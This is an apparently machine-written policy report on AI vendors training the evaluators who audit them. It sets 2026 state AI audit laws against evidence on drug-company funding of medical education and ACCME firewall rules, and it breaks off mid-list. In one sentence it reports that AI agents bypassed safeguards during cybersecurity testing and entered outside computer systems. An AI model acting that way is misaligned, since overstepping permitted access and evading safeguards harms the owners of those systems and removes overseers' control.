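# Vendor Involvement in Training the People Who Scrutinize Vendors' AI Systems

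## Who checks AI systems and how vendors take part in their training

Companies that sell AI systems also help train the people whose job is to check those systems. They pay for courses, write lessons, send teachers and issue certificates, and they decide who may practise on the product and on what terms. In this report, a vendor is any company that sells or supplies the product under scrutiny, including developers of AI models and the cloud providers that rent out the computers the models run on. A scrutineer is anyone whose job includes judging a vendor's product or conduct, such as an auditor, a regulator, a judge or a procurement official. An evaluator is a scrutineer who tests or assesses AI systems.

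The worry is that people who learn their trade from a company will go easier on it. This concern long predates AI. Drug companies have paid for part of doctors' continuing education for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. It became a practical issue for AI in 2026, when several US states passed laws that depend on outside evaluators. Few such evaluators exist yet, so more will have to be trained.

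### Why evaluators are in demand

Most outside evaluation of AI has so far been voluntary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual arrangements, in which the developer either gives an evaluator access or commissions and pays for the evaluation. Either way, the developer controls the terms. The work ranges from red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to make it misbehave) to reading logs and interviewing the developer's staff.

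Policymakers grew less willing to accept this arrangement during 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked such incidents to policymakers' view that a company should not assess its own safety if its agents can act in ways it does not expect.

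Illinois went furthest by requiring independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from January 1, 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. California and New York had already made large developers publish their safety plans, but neither state's law requires an independent audit of compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's client note *Illinois SB 315 signals next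 phase of AI regulation* (2026).

California instead began by setting up a licensing system. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a status called independent verification organization (IVO) for AI auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria. No company has to hire an IVO. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone outside the registry from selling or conducting a covered AI audit from that date. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls that a system needs to comply with state law.

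Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five verification organizations for a pilot program. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) lists the bill as signed on June 2, 2026. Its provisions take effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). AI companies join voluntarily and may use proof of verification as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage. Congress has a stricter proposal before it, the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026, under which licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers every six months.

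All of these laws require competent people but are vague about where the competence comes from. SB 813 requires personnel with "sufficient technical expertise". The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, requires "demonstrated competence" and experience in employing or contracting people who know frontier-model safety. Connecticut requires applicants to list their staff's qualifications. The financial rules are much stricter. The Illinois text forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, and both it and SB 813 forbid pay that depends on the result. Neither has a rule about who taught the auditor. AB 1405 bars an auditor with any "other interest or relationship" likely to impair objectivity, and a regulator could perhaps apply those words to a sponsored course, but only by reading them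 very broadly.

The obvious people to train AI evaluators work for the vendors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

### Five ways into the classroom

A vendor can just pay for training, as a drug company does when it gives a medical society a grant for a seminar that the society plans and teaches. A vendor can also write the content, as Amazon Web Services did with its Cloud Audit Academy, a course for people who audit systems running in the cloud. It can supply the teachers. A model developer, for example, might send an engineer to spend a day showing a regulator's staff how to red-team a chatbot. It can issue the credential, as Microsoft does for people who pass its exams on Azure, its cloud service. And it can control access to the product that trainees practise on.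 *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites as examples AI developers that offer safety researchers free credits for querying their models, and cloud companies that run academic programmes supplying computing.

One company may do all five, but they carry different risks. A grant gives the vendor little influence over what is taught if someone else actually chooses the syllabus and speakers. A credential can shape what people learn even if they never took the vendor's course, because candidates study what the exam covers. Unlike most of the others, control of access can give the vendor influence after the course ends. An evaluator who learned on free credits will probably need more for the next project, and the vendor can decline to renew them.

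Adan and colleagues looked for the effect of such dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects. They used documents to code who designed each evaluation and who controlled its computing, data, funding and model access. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control those resources achieved partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep evaluating without risking one's access. The study also examines how evaluations are conducted, not training, but it identifies a way vendors can have power over evaluators without taking part in their training.

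### How a truthful course can weaken scrutiny

Critics fear what political scientists call regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, so influence alone does not qualify. Two of the channels they list bear closely on training. In information capture, industry shapes what policymakers know and which questions reach the agenda. In cultural capture, shared backgrounds, personal networks or deference to status lead officials to adopt industry's assumptions.

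Wei and colleagues asked US, EU and British policy experts about these channels in 17 interviews in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and cultural capture through status in seven, though most interviewees did not think US AI policy had already been captured. These are informed opinions about lawmakers and regulators, so applying them to evaluators in a classroom is an inference. The mechanisms fit that setting quite naturally, however, and none of them requires anyone to make a false statement.

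The simplest way vendor involvement can skew training is through omission. Every course leaves things out. A vendor's course on testing chatbots could cover malicious prompts well without covering which internal records an auditor should demand. Each slide would be accurate, but trainees would not learn that those records were worth asking for.

Vocabulary influences trainees more slowly. Evaluators use a list of risk categories to decide what to look for, so whoever supplies the list settles part of the evaluation in advance. Kalkar and colleagues make this criticism of the emerging US regime as a whole. They cite a draft bill from the developer Anthropic under which government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Illinois defines catastrophic risk similarly. An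 evaluator trained on such a list may be excellent at testing whether a model will help with weapons, but have no category for reporting a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants. The categories could well be the right ones for the most dangerous models, but a trainee who has learned no others is poorly placed to judge whether they are.

California's statute gives vendors a legitimate role in writing this vocabulary. The agency must consider existing standards, including those published by AI companies, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors should stop any one firm from writing the standard around its own product, but it does less to counter assumptions that the whole industry shares.

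Training can also create personal ties between evaluators and vendors. A free course from likeable experts is a favour, and people tend to feel they should return a favour even when nobody asks them to. An evaluator who has spent a week with a vendor's engineers may also give them the benefit of the doubt over an odd test result that they would have asked strangers to explain. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that many current evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with developers' employees, to the point where the field risks becoming a "monoculture". They also cite work on forensic examiners, whose biases can affect what they notice and which evidence they pursue even when they don't intend to slant the result.

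Career dependence is the least subtle of these pressures. The companies under evaluation are also among the best employers for evaluators, and a vendor's certificate is most useful to someone who stays on good terms with the vendor and the companies around it. The California legislature chose a mild remedy for this problem. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to its digest, the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

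### The case for letting vendors teach

The company that built an AI system knows it better than anyone else. It has the training records, internal test results and a list of known failures, and it knows which safeguards surround the model and how they interact. An evaluator without that knowledge will miss faults. She may test a safeguard that the deployed product does not use, or overlook a serious failure in a log because she does not know what a normal log looks like. She will also report faults that do not exist, and a few such errors are enough to make engineers stop reading her reports.

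The new audits make this worse for people without training. Cooley notes that they require judgments about whether a model is safe and whether measures against catastrophic risk work, which companies' familiar financial, privacy and cybersecurity audits do not. In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise above every other condition for credible verification. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, but they call some industry participation in policy "both inevitable and desirable", especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing.

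Distance from the vendor did not help the state auditor in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used an algorithmic system and relied on its outside developers, from FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data. Kalkar and colleagues report that when the auditor asked for data, the agency could not provide any that was credible, complete and timely, and that this weakened later audits.

The pace of change is another reason to involve vendors. New models arrive every few months, so a university syllabus that takes a year to approve will describe systems nobody sells any more. If vendors withdrew from training tomorrow, many evaluators would go without, because there is no better independent course. A developer that has worked hard on safety also benefits from an auditor who can recognize that work, so it is implausible that vendors want only docile auditors. The Daily Herald reported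 that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit bill.

This is a strong case, and it establishes that evaluators need vendors' knowledge. Whether vendors must also choose the syllabus, grade the exam and pay for the training is a separate question. A vendor's engineer can explain how a safeguard works to a class whose reading list someone else chose. Much of the disagreement is about how much evaluators can learn from vendors without being influenced by them, which can be measured.

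### Measuring a critical stance

The outcome to measure is critical stance, meaning readiness to look for, recognize and report faults in a vendor's product. Training can affect these three behaviors differently. A vendor's course could make an evaluator much better at recognizing faults but less inclined to look for them, or more hesitant to put them in writing.

The best evidence is how auditors behave in real work, such as whether they ask for records that could embarrass the vendor and whether they report faults that are later confirmed. This evidence is scarce because companies keep most evaluations confidential and the true number of faults in a product is usually unknown. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill requires each audit report to list the personnel involved. This may eventually help a little, since researchers could in principle compare auditors with different training if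 developers do not redact the names.

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to see how well their staff perform analytic tasks, and Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI evaluators. An examiner can plant faults in a system and count how many each candidate finds. But such a test shows only what people can do when they have been told to look and have nothing to lose by finding a fault. An auditor who would find every planted fault may still let a real one pass when the client is a possible employer.

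Self-reported attitudes are the weakest evidence. Surveys at the end of a course are easy to run, but people will sincerely answer that the sponsor had no effect on them. If bias works without conscious intent, as the forensic research suggests, they cannot tell whether this is true. A careful skill test can be better evidence than a crude count of criticisms in real audits, because an auditor can pad a report with trivial complaints.

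One problem in interpreting such measurements is that people choose their courses. Suppose evaluators who took a vendor's course report four faults per audit and those who did not report six. The course may have led them to report two fewer faults per audit. Or the people who signed up may have already liked the vendor and reported four faults per audit before they enrolled, in which case the course had no effect. Random assignment to courses solves this problem, but few employers will agree to it. The usual substitute is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a new rule with the change in an unaffected group.

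A change in behaviour after training may also reflect real learning. A doctor who prescribes more of a sponsor's drug after a seminar may have been swayed by a sales pitch, or may have learned that the drug works. Similarly, an evaluator might be tested on 20 system logs, ten of which contain a planted fault. Before the course she flags 14 logs, eight correctly and six in error. Afterwards she flags nine. If eight of the nine are correct, the course has taught her to raise fewer false alarms while still finding as many faults. If only four are correct, she now misses six faults instead of two. A study that counted only her flags would show the same drop, from 14 to nine, in both cases.

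Telling ignorance from leniency therefore requires test cases where the right answer is known, and preferably products from a second vendor. If an evaluator misses more faults in products from the company that trained her than when the same faults are planted in a rival's products, ignorance probably isn't the reason. She may still have learned real skills, because a course can improve someone's general ability to find faults and still leave her more lenient toward the company that taught it.

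## Drug-company funding of doctors' continuing education

Medicine comes close to allowing that comparison. Rival drug companies often sell medicines that work in nearly the same way, each company pays for courses about them, and pharmacies keep records of what doctors prescribe afterwards. Researchers can therefore check whether doctors favour a company's drug over a rival that is about as good after taking that company's course. A few have done so since the 1980s.

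Practising doctors take continuing medical education (CME) courses to stay current, and often need them to keep their licence. A doctor choosing between two blood pressure drugs has to judge a seller's claims, although she is not an auditor and isn't expected to write a report on the drugs' faults. Her prescriptions leave a record of how she judged those claims.

### Who pays, who organizes and who speaks

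In the United States, a drug company usually funds an accredited course by giving money to an accredited provider, such as a medical school, a professional society or a commercial education company. The provider plans the course and recruits the speakers. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) oversees these providers and sets rules to keep funders out of the planning. It calls such grants "commercial support".

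ACCME (2026) reports that commercial support brought in $842 million in 2025, or 22% of providers' total income of $3.85 billion. Registration fees brought in 54%. Advertising and exhibits, such as the stands that companies rent at conferences, brought in another $847 million, also 22%. ACCME does not break down advertising and exhibit income by industry. If drug and device makers paid most of it, they supplied between a third and 44% of all income.

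Only 7% of activities received commercial support in 2025, but they accounted for 22% of physician interactions. A doctor who attends five activities is counted five times in that figure. Publishing and education companies received $674 million of the $842 million in commercial support. Professional societies received $64 million but earned $518 million from advertising and exhibits, so a society could turn down all commercial support and still depend on companies for much of its education income.

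Commercial education companies have an obvious reason to keep drug makers happy. Public Citizen's *Medical Education Services Suppliers* found that drug manufacturers made up an average of 76% of such a company's clients. In Review of Ophthalmology's *Can Continuing Medical Education Be Saved?*, a former organizer recalled a symposium in the early 2000s for which the drug company's marketing department sent the speakers their slides and its product manager had final approval of them. She added that this no longer happens.

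Industry used to provide a larger share of the income for these programmes. Fletcher (2008), in *Pharma and CME*, put commercial support at about $1.5 billion in 2006, or 60% of income. By 2013 it had fallen to nearly $660 million, a little over a quarter of income, according to HCPLive's *Industry Supported CME*. The older figures may not count quite the same things as the newer ones. In ACCME's series, support rose from $694 million in 2015 to $842 million in 2025, but its share of income fell from 28% to 22% because other income grew faster.

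Most of the speakers are doctors and academics. Some also belong to a speakers' bureau, a list of doctors whom a company pays to give talks. A provider can therefore choose its speaker freely and still pick someone the sponsor pays. Problems with handling teachers' ties to industry were the most common reason ACCME put providers on probation or demanded progress reports in 2025.

I.M. Matters' *Physicians wary of commercially supported CME, but loath to cut it* (2011) described a survey in which medical professionals worried about commercial bias, underestimated what courses cost to put on, and were unwilling to pay higher fees to eliminate sponsorship. Two federal health officials had proposed that doctors pay for their own courses, as lawyers and accountants do. Landers (2010), in *Industry support of CME under scrutiny*, put the cost at about $1,500 per doctor per year.

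### What speakers said about the sponsor's drug

*The Impact of Drug Company Funding* (Bowman, 1986) is the neatest study of course content, though also one of the oldest and smallest. It compared two courses on calcium channel blockers, a class of drugs that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. A different drug company had funded each course, and the university that sponsored both had guidelines to prevent commercial bias. Bowman counted how often each drug came up and noted whether the clinical effects mentioned were positive, negative or equivocal.

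The funder's drug received 31% of all drug mentions in one course and 60% in the other. Three calcium channel blockers were competing for American prescriptions at the time, so 31% was close to an even share, and a reviewer who only counted mentions would have found nothing wrong with the first course. In both courses, however, the effects mentioned for the funder's drug were more likely to be positive than those mentioned for its rivals. Speakers seldom compared the drugs directly, but when they did, they usually preferred the funder's.

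The two courses had different funders, and the favoured drug changed with the funder. If one drug really had been better, honest speakers at both courses should have preferred it.

Still, two courses at one university are too few to show how common such a slant was, and Bowman could not tell whether the companies influenced the speakers or just funded courses whose speakers already liked their drugs. The effect on the doctors in the audience is the same either way, but the two causes need different remedies. A rule against editing slides would address influence on speakers but would not stop a company from choosing courses with favorable speakers.

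Later reviews of a broader but mixed set of studies reached similar conclusions. A 1993 review of 36 studies found that company-sponsored courses may carry a commercial bias even under guidelines meant to ensure their independence. Wazana (2000), in *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, reported that sponsored CME highlighted the sponsor's drugs more than other CME did.

### What doctors prescribed afterwards

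A slanted lecture does little harm if doctors ignore it. In *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, Bowman and Pearle (1988) surveyed 374 doctors who attended three courses, asking about their prescribing just before the course and again six months later. Each course got most of its money from a single company. Two courses dealt with calcium channel blockers and one with beta blockers, both of which are blood pressure drugs.

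Overall, prescribing shifted toward the sponsors' drugs. *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008), by the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat, a critic of industry funding, lists the results of each course. After a course funded by the maker of Procardia, its share of the doctors' new prescriptions for calcium channel blockers rose from 47.9% to 53.5%. After a course funded by the maker of Cardizem, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1%, while Procardia's fell to 29.3%. After the beta-blocker course, the sponsor's drug, metoprolol, gained more than any competitor. Bowman and Pearle considered the competing drugs basically similar in benefits, side effects and cost, so doctors had little medical reason to switch.

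Procardia's ups and downs are more informative than any single rise, because it lost ground only after its competitor's course. If doctors everywhere had been moving towards Cardizem in those years for reasons unrelated to the courses, Procardia should have lost ground after both.

Still, the survey has serious weaknesses. Fewer than half of the doctors at the beta-blocker course returned the form, both before the course (49.4%) and after it (42.9%). For that course and the Procardia course, Bowman and Pearle could not match each doctor's two answers, so part of any change may be due to different doctors replying. They could match forms only for the Cardizem course, for 121 of its 197 attendees. Among those 121, the proportion who chose Cardizem most often for new patients rose from 22.3% to 33.9%, a difference of about 14 doctors.

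The doctors also reported their own prescribing from memory, which would distort the comparison if the course changed the errors they made. Hours of lectures about Cardizem could make a doctor remember her Cardizem prescriptions better, and she would then report an increase that never took place. A doctor who consistently overestimates does not distort the comparison, because her error appears in both answers and cancels out.

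Even if the increase was real, the lectures may not have caused it. Bowman and Pearle suggested that sales representatives could have spoken to the doctors at the course or visited them later, or that the course could have been part of a larger advertising campaign. They also thought that doctors who enjoyed the course might have come to like the company that helped pay for it, and therefore its drug. In that case, even perfectly balanced slides would not have removed the effect.

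Orlowski and Wateska avoided the memory problem by using pharmacy records. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), they tracked the use of two new intravenous drugs, an antibiotic and a heart drug, at a large hospital whose doctors had accepted free trips to company symposia in holiday resorts. Ten doctors went to each symposium, and the company also paid for their partners. Hospitals could give the drugs only to inpatients, so the pharmacy's inventory records covered all of their use.

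Orlowski and Wateska tracked the use of both drugs for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the heart drug rose from 34 to 87. Other large American hospitals did not show this pattern over the same period. Before they left, most of the doctors thought that such a trip would not change their prescribing.

This is in effect a rough difference-in-differences study with one hospital in the affected group. Anything else that happened at that hospital around the same time, such as advertisements or sales visits, would look like an effect of the symposium. The records also cover the whole hospital, not just the 20 travellers, and the treatment included a resort holiday as well as a lecture. The study is good evidence that doctors misjudge how a company's hospitality will affect them, but it provides little evidence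 about the effect of a plain medical-school course funded by a company grant.

A 1994 study by Chren comes closest to the work of a scrutineer, because it looked at which drugs doctors wanted their hospital to approve. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chren compared 36 doctors in Cleveland who had asked for a drug to be added to the hospital's approved list with 69 who had not. The odds of requesting a company's drug were 7.9 times as high among doctors who had accepted its money to attend a symposium. With so few doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 55.6, so the true association could be slight or very large. Chren also could not show whether the money came before the preference for the drug, since a company may well invite doctors who already like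 its drug.

Newer data have the same problem. Lieb's 2014 study used the prescribing records of 160 German doctors. Generics made up 83% of prescriptions among doctors who never went to sponsored events and 76% among those who did. But doctors who distrust drug companies probably avoid their events and prescribe generics anyway. Also, only 11.5% of the doctors Lieb contacted took part.

### How reviewers graded the evidence

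Critics of industry funding cite Wazana's review most readily. It covered 29 studies and concluded that attending sponsored CME was associated with more prescribing of the sponsor's drug. Most of those studies were about other kinds of contact with drug companies, though. Carlat (2008) acknowledged in *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* that only two dealt exclusively with accredited CME. Wazana also extracted the data alone, with no second reader to catch mistakes.

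The German guideline *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital* draws on Wazana's work to claim that funded CME raises prescribing of the sponsor's drugs by 5.5% to 18.7%. The upper figure exactly matches the rise in Cardizem's share in Bowman and Pearle's survey, and the lower one almost exactly matches the rise in Procardia's. The range therefore seems to come from two courses in one survey from the 1980s rather than from many studies. The figures are also percentage points of market share, not growth in the number of prescriptions.

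Brax and colleagues were more systematic, with two reviewers independently selecting the studies, extracting the data and judging each study's risk of bias. They included 19 studies of contact between practising doctors and drug companies. Fifteen consistently linked that contact to more prescribing of the promoted drug, higher costs or worse prescribing, and the other four had mixed results. None of the 19 measured what happened to patients.

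Brax and colleagues could combine six of the studies, which gave an odds ratio of 2.52. If 20 out of 100 doctors without company contact favour a drug, that ratio would correspond to about 39 out of 100 among doctors with contact. But only two of the six studies (Chren's and Bowman and Pearle's) involved funded education. The rest measured sales visits, free samples and meals. Brax and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed by type of contact, but the two studies of funded education were small and unlikely to reveal a difference.

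Brax and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate on GRADE, a widely used scale for the quality of medical evidence. The rating reflects confidence that an association exists, not that company contact causes the change in prescribing. They marked Bowman and Pearle's survey as high risk on four of five criteria, including its response rates and its reliance on self-report. Orlowski and Wateska's study did better on measurement but failed on confounding, partly because the heart drug had been on the hospital's list for about 20 months before the symposium. Removing the two riskiest studies barely changed the combined result, but one of those was Bowman and Pearle's, so the remaining studies provide even less evidence about courses.

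Another large review, *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010), covered 58 studies of information that came directly from drug companies, for example through sales visits and company meetings. Spurling and colleagues found 38 studies linking such information to more frequent prescribing and no good evidence that it improved prescribing overall. They advised doctors to avoid information from drug companies altogether. However, they deliberately left out courses funded by unrestricted grants, which give the company no formal say over the content. Citing the review against such courses assumes that a grant works like a sales visit, which is the point in dispute.

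### The defence of funded courses

ACCME commissioned its own review of whether commercial support biases CME, by Ronald Cervero and Jiang He of the University of Georgia. In 2008 they reported "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that it does, in the words of MM+M (2008), a trade magazine for medical marketers. ACCME also paid for an update, Cervero and Gaines's *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*, which came to the same conclusion. The website Policy & Medicine was less careful in *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME* (2014), which said in its headline that the update "Finds No Bias".

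Cervero and He argued, in part, that a rise in prescribing might have been good for patients, since none of the 29 studies in Wazana's review measured whether patients fared better or worse. *The Role of Industry Interactions with the ACG* (2012), a defence of industry ties in gastroenterology, took up this point and called for rigorous studies. Carlat replied that ACCME had asked about bias, and that Cervero and He had switched to harm once the evidence of bias became awkward. A course's harmlessness would not be enough to justify credit, because a biased advertisement may also harm no patients and doctors get no credit for reading it.

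Carlat is right on this narrower question. If doctors drift towards whichever of several similar drugs is made by the company that paid for the course, the funding has affected their judgment, whether or not any patient suffers. But Cervero and He also made a stronger objection, that the courses Bowman and Pearle studied predated some of ACCME's current rules. Sales representatives, for instance, can no longer approach doctors at an accredited course. The content study and the before-and-after prescribing studies all predate ACCME's 2004 standards, so they cannot show how much bias remains under the newer rules.

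The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* adds two complaints about method: that doctors choose which presentations to attend, a familiar problem, and that researchers have mostly studied situations in which promotion could only do harm. Bowman and Pearle's survey shows why the second complaint is hard to answer. They could treat a switch as a sign of influence because the drugs were so similar, but for the same reason no switch could have helped a patient much. Such a study could never show the benefit of a course that taught doctors about a better drug.

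Defenders of company funding most often cite the views of the people who attend the courses. *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues, 2010) examined evaluation forms from 213 live courses run by the University of California, San Francisco. Companies paid at least half the costs of 46 courses and 20% to 49% of the costs of another 45. At the median course, 97% of respondents said they had seen no commercial bias. The percentage who reported none did not vary with the amount of company funding or with a score designed to predict the risk of bias.

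A survey at the Cleveland Clinic had much the same result. MM+M reported that between 97.3% and 99.2% of participants considered their course "satisfactorily free from commercial bias". Online courses have produced even fewer complaints. In *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, which covers more than a million completed evaluations, 0.84% of doctors reported bias in courses with commercial support and 0.48% in courses without it, a ratio of 1.75.

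These surveys are large, and they are evidence that speakers at funded courses did not regularly deliver crude sales pitches, since more than 3% of doctors would surely have noticed. Omissions are harder to catch, because a doctor has to know about a side effect already to notice that a lecture left it out. A course with no bias and a course with a well-hidden omission would therefore both score about 97%.

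Steinman told Landers that there may have been bias that "participants just couldn't see". An organizer could easily test for this directly by leaving a known hazard out of a lecture for a randomly chosen half of the audience, then asking everyone whether the talk was balanced. If both halves gave it the same score, the question would be worthless as a check for omissions. None of these surveys included such a test or compared the answers with an independent reading of the slides.

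Providers still rely on the question. In Marshall University's *2025 annual global report*, every attendee of every accredited activity answered that it was free of commercial bias. Other routine measurements are unlikely to detect bias that attendees miss. By ACCME's count, providers assessed learners' competence in 95% of activities in 2025, but used an objective measure, such as a test or observation, in only a quarter of those. They objectively measured learners' performance in about 7% of all activities.

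### What a pain course in Toronto left out

Navindra Persaud attended a week-long course on pain as a medical student at the University of Toronto and later became a doctor and researcher. In *Questionable content of an industry-supported medical school lecture series* (2013), he checked the course's lectures on painkillers against their sources. The course was for medical students, so it was not CME, but few other sponsored courses have been checked as closely.

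From 2004 the course was mandatory for second-year medical students, who took it alongside students of nursing, pharmacy and other health professions. The university centre that ran it received money from several sources, including companies that sold opioids. Drug companies contributed at least CAN$117,000 to developing the sessions between 2002 and 2006. The guest lecturer on painkillers belonged to speakers' bureaus of some of the same companies, but this was not disclosed to students in the course manual or lecture notes. Students could also take home a free reference book on pain that one of the sponsors had paid for and held the copyright to.

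The most dangerous error was in a diagram the lecturer showed, a "modified" version of the World Health Organization (WHO) pain ladder. In the original, the WHO tells doctors to start with mild drugs and move up to stronger ones only if they need to.

| Step | WHO pain ladder | Version in the lectures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-opioids | Aspirin, paracetamol | Aspirin, acetaminophen (another name for paracetamol), NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory drugs) |
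| 2. Weak opioids | Codeine | Codeine, tramadol, **oxycodone** |
| 3. Strong opioids | Morphine | Morphine, **oxycodone**, hydromorphone, fentanyl, methadone, buprenorphine |

The WHO's ladder does not include oxycodone, but the lecturer's version put it on both opioid steps, as a weak drug like codeine and as a strong one like morphine. Oxycodone is at least 1.5 times as potent as morphine. A young doctor who remembered it as a weak opioid could prescribe it too early and at too high a dose.

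The lecturer also overstated how well opioids work against long-term pain not caused by cancer. One slide quoted a review in a medical journal as finding "strong consistent evidence" that they relieve such pain and improve function. Persaud looked up the review and could not find the sentence. The review did conclude that opioids were effective overall, but the lecturer left out its warning that most trials were too short to show how long the benefit lasts or whether patients go on to abuse the drugs.

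Elsewhere the slant came from what the lecturer chose to include. He told students that opioids had never been shown to damage organs directly when patients take them as treatment, but cited no studies on addiction, misuse or death. He did cite a study linking acetaminophen, a cheap alternative, to heart problems. Every practice case ended with an opioid prescription. A student could have checked each of these items, found most of them defensible, and still come away with the wrong idea of which drugs to worry about.

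Anyone could see that the ladder listed oxycodone twice, but finding the invented quotation took a trip to the library. Second-year students were unlikely to notice the missing studies on addiction because they generally did not know such studies existed. A curriculum committee reportedly reviewed the content every year, yet for years nobody acted on even the repeated oxycodone entry. The programme also received a teaching award. Persaud, who had sat through the lectures, told Global News, in *Patient safety may have been put at risk*, that they had seemed appropriate to him at the time.

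The university learned of the concerns in 2010. It stopped handing out the book and began to disclose speakers' conflicts of interest, but the lecturer returned that year with similar content. The medical faculty dropped him only afterwards. In 2013 the university contacted almost 1,400 former students, some of whom had been treating patients for years, and told them to disregard what they had learned about oxycodone.

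Persaud did not show that any patient came to harm and could not show that the sponsors had dictated anything. The university denied finding actual bias. An associate dean told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that the university had acted because the lecturer's relationship with Purdue Pharma, a maker of oxycodone, created the "potential" for bias. According to Otras Voces en Educación's *How big pharma can impact the education of med school students*, the lecturer maintained that he had full control of the book's content and that it reflected his own practice and the best knowledge available at the time.

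He may well have been sincere, which would make the case harder to guard against. The mistaken belief that oxycodone is weaker than morphine was common among doctors and good for sales. According to court documents that Persaud cites, from a 2007 American case against three executives of the drug's manufacturer, some employees had decided not to correct it. A company in that position can support a lecturer who already shares the mistake, without having to write anyone's slides. The university's centre invited this lecturer even though it had qualified teachers without such ties on its own faculty.

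## Rules that separate the funder from the course in medical education

Accredited medical courses in the United States have had written rules about company money since 1992. The original version required disclosure of financial ties to the audience but did not forbid them. In an interview (*Medical Education*, 2003), an expert on these rules pointed out that this left doctors in the audience to judge for themselves whether a talk was biased, and that they might not notice the tie at all.

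The next version, ACCME (2004), relied more on firewalls, which are rules that stop a funder from influencing a course's content, teachers or assessment, or that keep the funder away from trainees. It made course providers identify and resolve every teacher's conflict of interest before the course began. The current version, ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020), took full effect on January 1, 2022. Eight accrediting bodies in the health professions have adopted it.

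### What the standards require

ACCME does not accredit companies whose main business is making or selling healthcare products "used by or on patients". It calls such a business an "ineligible company", a term that covers drug and device makers and the advertising agencies that work for them. A drug company's education subsidiary is also ineligible, however well the company separates the two, and the company can't organize a course jointly with an accredited provider. Companies that sell electronic health records or software can be accredited, although they too sell products to hospitals.

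The provider must plan the course, choose the teachers and evaluate the results without "any influence or involvement" from an ineligible company's owners or employees. The 2004 rules required only that these decisions be free of the company's "control". They also barred a company from making its grant conditional on the provider taking its advice, which suggests that the company could still offer advice. Under the new wording, a provider would struggle to defend even a friendly suggestion from the company about whom to invite.

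Employees of these companies may not teach, with three exceptions. They can speak on subjects unrelated to their employer's business, or on basic science and research methods if they make no recommendations about care. Technicians can also show doctors how to use a medical device safely, provided they do not recommend whether or when to use it. The last exception is a practical answer to the argument that only the manufacturer really understands the product, because the technician explains how the device works and somebody else teaches doctors how to decide when a patient needs it.

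The standards are much less strict about paid speakers and consultants, because they are not employees. The provider collects a list of each teacher's ties to ineligible companies and decides which are relevant to the course. It must then "mitigate" those ties before the teacher starts work, and disclose them to the audience. The standards do not list what counts as mitigation, but a provider might, for example, ask a colleague without ties to review the slides. A consultant can therefore lecture on a company's drug, even though a part-time employee who earns far less from the company cannot.

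The Toronto lecturer on painkillers could probably have taught under these standards too. The course provider would have had to disclose his ties, and the free book a sponsor paid for would have broken the rule against companies paying directly for course expenses. Whether anyone would have caught the altered pain ladder depends on how carefully the provider checked his slides.

The provider also has to control the money. It signs an agreement with the company before the course, keeps accounts of the grant and tells the audience who paid. It may use the grant to pay teachers or to lower the price for everyone, but not for an attendee's travel or hotel. A teacher's fee paid from the grant does not count as a financial tie between the teacher and the company.

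Companies may still advertise and rent exhibition stands near an accredited course, as long as this is not a condition of the grant. Slides and handouts cannot carry company logos, and an online course cannot make doctors click through an advertisement. The main changes from 2004 were these:

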